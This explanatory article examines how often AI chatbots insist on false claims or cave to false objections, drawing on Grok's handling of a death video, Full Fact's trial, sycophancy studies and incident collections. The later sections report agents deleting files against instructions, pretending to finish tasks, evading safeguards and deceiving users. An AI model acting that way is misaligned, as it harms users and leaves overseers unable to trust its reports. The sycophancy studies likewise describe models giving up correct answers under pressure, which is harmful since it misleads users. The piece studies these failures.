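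It is unclear whether Grok had processed the footage, a still frame or only the words around it. A single frame might show only a man speaking into a microphone. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, where joke edits are common, so "meme edit" was a plausible description of a startling clip. Neither explanation excuses the later replies, because by then a user had told Grok what happened in the video.

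Grok did not immediately accept news reports of the death either. Engadget describes another reply in which Grok wrote that several news outlets and Trump had confirmed the death, but still called the post a "meme" that seemed to be satire. The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture had also rejected true reports, but Grok cited the confirmation and dismissed it in the same message.

By Thursday morning Grok's posts acknowledged that Kirk was dead. They still mentioned a "meme video", now described as "unrelated", which was part of the story Grok had invented to support its earlier claim that he had survived. Some posts making that claim were still online when Futurism reported on them.

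NDTV, citing the monitoring group NewsGuard, reported that Perplexity's account on X made a similar mistake a day after Kirk was killed, saying he had never been shot and was "still alive".

### Errors that survived a published correction

Users on X were correcting Grok within hours, before many fact-checkers had published anything. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots respond once a correction is available. For five months, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini about claims, pictures and videos circulating online, before and after Full Fact had written about them. The reporters recorded 39 major errors.

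Many of these errors seem to come from confusing scenes that look alike. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok took Spanish football fans for protesters in Albania. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as the Handforth Parish Council meeting, a bad-tempered British meeting from December 2020 whose video went viral. The systems also accepted AI-generated pictures as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

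Of the 39 errors, 33 came before Full Fact published its article on the subject and six came after. Five of the six were repeats. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The sixth error was new. Grok stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, a claim that ChatGPT had defended in the spring.

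Most of the errors did not recur. Full Fact first recorded 11 errors. Four systems accepted the Artemis image, three accepted the human chain, and four gave the wrong date for a march in London. It later listed four errors, two about the Artemis image and one about each of the others. The published corrections may have helped, but other news coverage, changes to the systems and randomness in their replies could each explain part of the drop.

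A correction on a website affects a reply only if the system retrieves it or its developer later trains on it. A system that repeats an error may never have retrieved the correction, or it may have retrieved it and produced the same answer anyway, which would be much closer to insisting.

Full Fact's reporters asked neutral questions and did not argue with the answers, so none of the 39 errors meets the second condition for a case. They could have objected by pasting the published fact check into the conversation, and the next reply would have shown whether the system kept its claim.

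## How often systems insist, and how often they give way

Users have caught chatbots from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta insisting on falsehoods, but the published transcripts don't show how often this happens. People publish conversations that are funny, alarming or useful in court, and almost nobody posts one in which a chatbot gave a wrong date and corrected it at the first objection.

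Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot insists on a falsehood in one of every 100,000 conversations. In a billion conversations, it would do so 10,000 times. If one in 100 of the affected users posted the transcript, 100 transcripts would be online, enough to make the behavior look common. Yet someone who started five conversations a day would wait about 55 years, on average, to see it once.

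When a chatbot insists on a falsehood convincingly, the user may believe it and never report the exchange. Published disputes therefore probably overrepresent absurd errors relative to plausible ones.

Even with complete records of every conversation, the rate at which a chatbot insists on falsehoods could be calculated in several ways. Suppose that in a million conversations a chatbot makes 50,000 false claims, users object to 2,000 of them, and the chatbot insists 400 times. It has insisted in 0.04% of conversations, on 0.8% of its false claims, and after 20% of objections. Only the last figure shows how likely the chatbot is to insist once a user has objected. Measuring it requires challenging wrong answers, but researchers often start with a correct answer and test whether a false objection changes it.

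### Fifty repetitions of a false statement

Jordan Rodriguez and seven colleagues, most of them at the University of Arizona, tested whether repeating a false statement could get a model to accept it. They wrote 100 false statements, ranging from "a square has five sides" to claims about obscure subjects, and repeated them up to 50 times in a conversation. Their paper, *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026.

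The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek's R1. According to Digital Trends, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of affirming false statements, at 12.3% of interactions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.08%, and both GPT-4o models stayed below 1%.

GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. Financial Express reports that in 34 of the 100 sequences, the model rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again, which the researchers call "conversational reverberation". The same conversation could therefore make GPT-3.5 look firm or gullible, depending on where a reader stopped.

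*Study*, Kelley's account for the university, quotes the senior author, Marvin Slepian, complaining that after three years of work there are "still the same unfixed characteristics". The results only partly support him. Every model gave way at times, but GPT-4o did so far less often than GPT-3.5, an older model from the same company.

All seven models were more likely to accept false statements about obscure topics, perhaps because they had seen less text about them in training. Users also tend to know less about these topics, so they are less able to notice when a chatbot changes a correct answer.

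The researchers also tried arguing with the models instead of repeating themselves. Most resisted fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of that increase may not be real, because the model often replied with sarcasm, which the researchers found hard to classify and which can be mistaken for agreement.

#### Did the models correct themselves?

These results all measure how often models give way. A separate part of the study comes closer to measuring how often they insist. The researchers showed a model its own earlier replies in which it had affirmed a false statement.

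| Model | False replies it corrected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None of four |

Claude's result, which appears to be the worst, rests on only four replies. Those may be all the errors it made, since 0.08% of 5,000 replies (100 statements repeated 50 times each) is four. A model that normally corrects half of its errors would leave four in a row uncorrected about one time in 16. Digital Trends notes that the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few replies.

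By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 had made about 615 errors, so if the researchers showed it most of them, its 32% correction rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

But even this test did not reproduce a dispute. According to Financial Express, the researchers showed the models their replies in new conversations, so the history that had produced each error was gone. Zhang and colleagues had already found that models reject many of their own false claims in a new session. The errors also came from accepting statements the researchers had supplied. By contrast, when Schwartz questioned *Varghese*, ChatGPT was defending a case it had invented, probably with the invented details still in its context.

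The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the seven, dates from January 2025. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot released in 2026 would respond to a correction.

A small medical study came closer to testing a real objection, though again with older models. *The Doctors of the Future* tested ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about andrology, the medicine of male reproductive health, then challenged the poor answers with corrective prompts.

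After a challenge, the average score for GPT-4o's nine poor answers rose from 3.37 to 7.37. The average for Gemini's 18 poor answers rose from 3.66 to 6.11, and for ChatGPT-4's 13 it rose only from 3.30 to 4.84. GPT-4o's scores also varied much more than before, which suggests that some answers improved greatly while others stayed about as poor. These figures can't be used to calculate how often the models insisted on falsehoods, because a medical answer can score badly for being incomplete without being false. They show that a model can correct some of its errors when challenged and still leave others in place.

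### When the chatbot was right about the climate

In a study for UNESCO, researchers at University College London asked 15 models about climate science, then disputed their correct answers to see whether the models would give way. UNESCO and the university presented the report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate summit on 16 November 2026.

According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed the correct answers. Some models came to endorse false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

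All 15 models eventually agreed with false claims, but they still gave the right answer more than half the time after repeated challenges. Subtracting the drop from 90% leaves an accuracy of 55% to 59%.

News reports give another figure from the study, "eight out of 10", in three incompatible ways.

- IBTimes UK applies it to the answers that models changed for the worse, and says that in eight of 10 such cases the change came at the first mild pushback.
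- Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* applies it to all mild disagreements, and says that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of 10.
- TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* applies it to the models, and says that eight out of 10 changed their responses.

Hindustan Times quotes an ambiguous sentence from the report: "Eight times out of 10, models pivoted at the very first sign" of mild disagreement. If it meant that models abandoned 80% of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points, from 90% to 18%. It fell by less than half that much, so the IBTimes UK version fits best.

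On that reading, the models lost between 34% and 39% of their correct answers, about four-fifths of them at the first mild disagreement. They therefore lost roughly three in 10 correct answers after one mild objection, far fewer than eight in 10. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the 90% starting point applies to the same questions.

Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, called the behavior a "design flaw" and said models are "incentivised to agree with their user". Training could well have this effect if the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreeable ones. However, a fall in accuracy doesn't show why the models gave way.

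The climate result looks much worse than most of the Arizona results, but the objections were different. Some of the Arizona statements were obviously false, such as the one about the square, while the UCL researchers sometimes used plausible-sounding fabrications about climate science, which are harder to reject. The percentages also measure different things, since the Arizona figures are shares of individual interactions, and the climate figures describe how many answers were still correct after a challenge.

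The climate figure also doesn't measure how often the models insisted on falsehoods. They got about one in 10 neutral questions wrong, and objecting truthfully to each of those wrong answers would have tested this directly.

#### Adding detail to somebody else's falsehood

A chatbot that gives way may also invent support for the user's claim. Stuff (2026) describes an experiment from a paper accepted at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A model wrote true and false statements about a film or book, and in a separate conversation judged whether each was true. The researchers then presented its false statements as though a user believed them, with openings such as "For me, I really love the scene where …"

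Models often accepted statements that they had earlier identified as false, and some embellished them. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, when the systems invented a reference to Hitler in a film, they often put accurate historical details about him into scenes that don't exist.

Such a reply contains invented details, like Bing's excuses about the user's phone, but here they support the user's side. If a published screenshot begins with the embellished scene, the chatbot could appear to have started the falsehood.

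### Two errors that pull against each other

Whether a chatbot should keep its claim after an objection depends on whether the claim is true.

| | The chatbot keeps its claim | The chatbot drops its claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is false and the user is right** | Insisting | Correct retraction |
| **The claim is true and the user is wrong** | Correct resistance | Sycophancy |

The Arizona repetition test and the climate study measure cases in the bottom row. The disputes about the year, *Varghese* and "seventeen" belong in the top row. A low score for sycophancy doesn't imply a high score for insisting, because a good system would avoid both.

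If a system can't distinguish correct objections from false ones, making it insist on falsehoods less often makes it give way to false objections more often, by the same number of percentage points. For example, a chatbot that gives way to 60% of objections, regardless of who is right, will insist after 40% of the correct objections and give way to 60% of the false ones, which is sycophancy. Training it to give way 90% of the time would lower the first rate to 10% but raise the second to 90%.

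Lowering both requires information that distinguishes the two kinds of objection, such as a web search or a program that counts letters. Real models often have some of that information from training, so they don't face this exact trade-off. But when they lack it, a general tendency to resist or to yield will help in one row of the table and hurt in the other. ChatGPT was wrong to reject a pasted BBC report about Maduro, though the same response to a forged report would have been right.

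*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) introduced DuET-PD, which tests both whether a model holds on to wrong answers and whether it gives up correct ones. The researchers first ask the model a question about general knowledge or safety. If it answers wrongly, they argue for the correct answer, and if it answers correctly, they argue for a wrong one. They continue over several turns with different persuasive techniques and record when the model changes its position.

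A test like this can expose a model that looks good only because it agrees with everybody, since it would accept every correction on the first path and every falsehood on the other. To find out what the perfect scores in the Arizona correction test mean, researchers would need to ask the models to reconsider true replies as well as false ones.

The work on DuET-PD also produced Holistic DPO, a training method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), says the method balances positive and negative examples of persuasion. If every example rewarded a model for standing firm, it might learn to ignore valid corrections. Including examples in which it should change its answer rewards it for assessing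 the argument.

Training a model for an unrelated purpose can also affect how easily it gives way. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared original models with versions trained to sound warmer. The researchers added false beliefs to some questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals.

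The warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions, so only about four points of that 11-point increase seem to come from sycophantic agreement with the user's stated belief. The user stated that belief before the model answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth would make a model quicker to retract its own errors.

### What 698 incidents can show

Counting real conversations seems a better way to measure how common a behavior is than setting up artificial ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience write that one weakness of laboratory experiments is that they don't measure how often scheming happens in practice. They tried to address this by collecting posts from X, including the case of the user whom Grok misled about a review queue.

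The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts published between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The first round of filtering left 183,420 posts, and 895 of those scored high enough to count. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. They checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand to make sure each counted only once.

This count can include cases in which no system insisted on a falsehood. An agent that ignored an instruction and openly deleted files could qualify without making any false claim. Common Dreams mentions agents that pretended to have completed tasks, and such cases can also qualify even if the user never questioned the agent.

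The scoring excluded ordinary errors, so many clear cases of insisting would probably not qualify. For example, a chatbot that kept getting the year wrong would be unlikely to qualify unless something else suggested a hidden goal. The collection would also miss a spoken dispute posted only as a TikTok video.

Incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Incidents per 10,000 of those posts rose from about 21 to about 60, so a general increase in talk about misbehaving AI doesn't fully explain the rise.

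The increase could still have causes other than a change in the systems' behavior. If five times as many people were letting agents work on their files by March, incidents would rise fivefold even if the agents were no more likely to misbehave. Users might also have become better at noticing such behavior or more willing to post the evidence. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to know how many conversations and agent tasks took place each month, which they can't learn from posts on X.

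Later figures suggest that the monthly count fluctuates. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, almost 94% more than in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies about 158 in June. If the Centre was still counting in the same way, the July increase only returned the count to roughly its level in the month to 12 March. These figures need more caution than those in the Centre's paper because the 0dev page is a short secondhand summary.

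### One database entry for nearly 700 cases

Public incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, often from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the Centre's whole study of 698 cases, so someone counting entries would record them as one incident.

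The entry's summary, labeled "AI generated", describes the cases as chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deceiving users. This helps readers find the study but doesn't show how many of those users had objected to a false claim. Each entry in a database like this is closer to a news story than to an event, so one entry can cover a single conversation with serious consequences or a study of hundreds of conversations.

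Relying on the news also affects which incidents a database includes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that reporters favor incidents that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, especially if somebody died. Big sis Billie's conversation with Thongbue Wongbandue was therefore much more likely to attract coverage than a wrong date that wasted 10 minutes of someone's time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that reports can take months to reach a database.

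METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI models, listed 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. It scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception, and 25 involved both. The catalogue is useful for studying agents that exceed their instructions and conceal it, but less so for studying a chatbot that wrongly repeats "It's still three", because that chatbot has not exceeded any instructions.

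The companies that run chatbots are better placed to measure how often their systems insist on falsehoods, because they have the ordinary conversations that nobody posts. A company could randomly sample conversations in which a user disputed a factual claim, have people check the claim, and sort each reply into one of the four boxes in the table above. Unlike Full Fact's trial, this sample would include users who argued with the answers.
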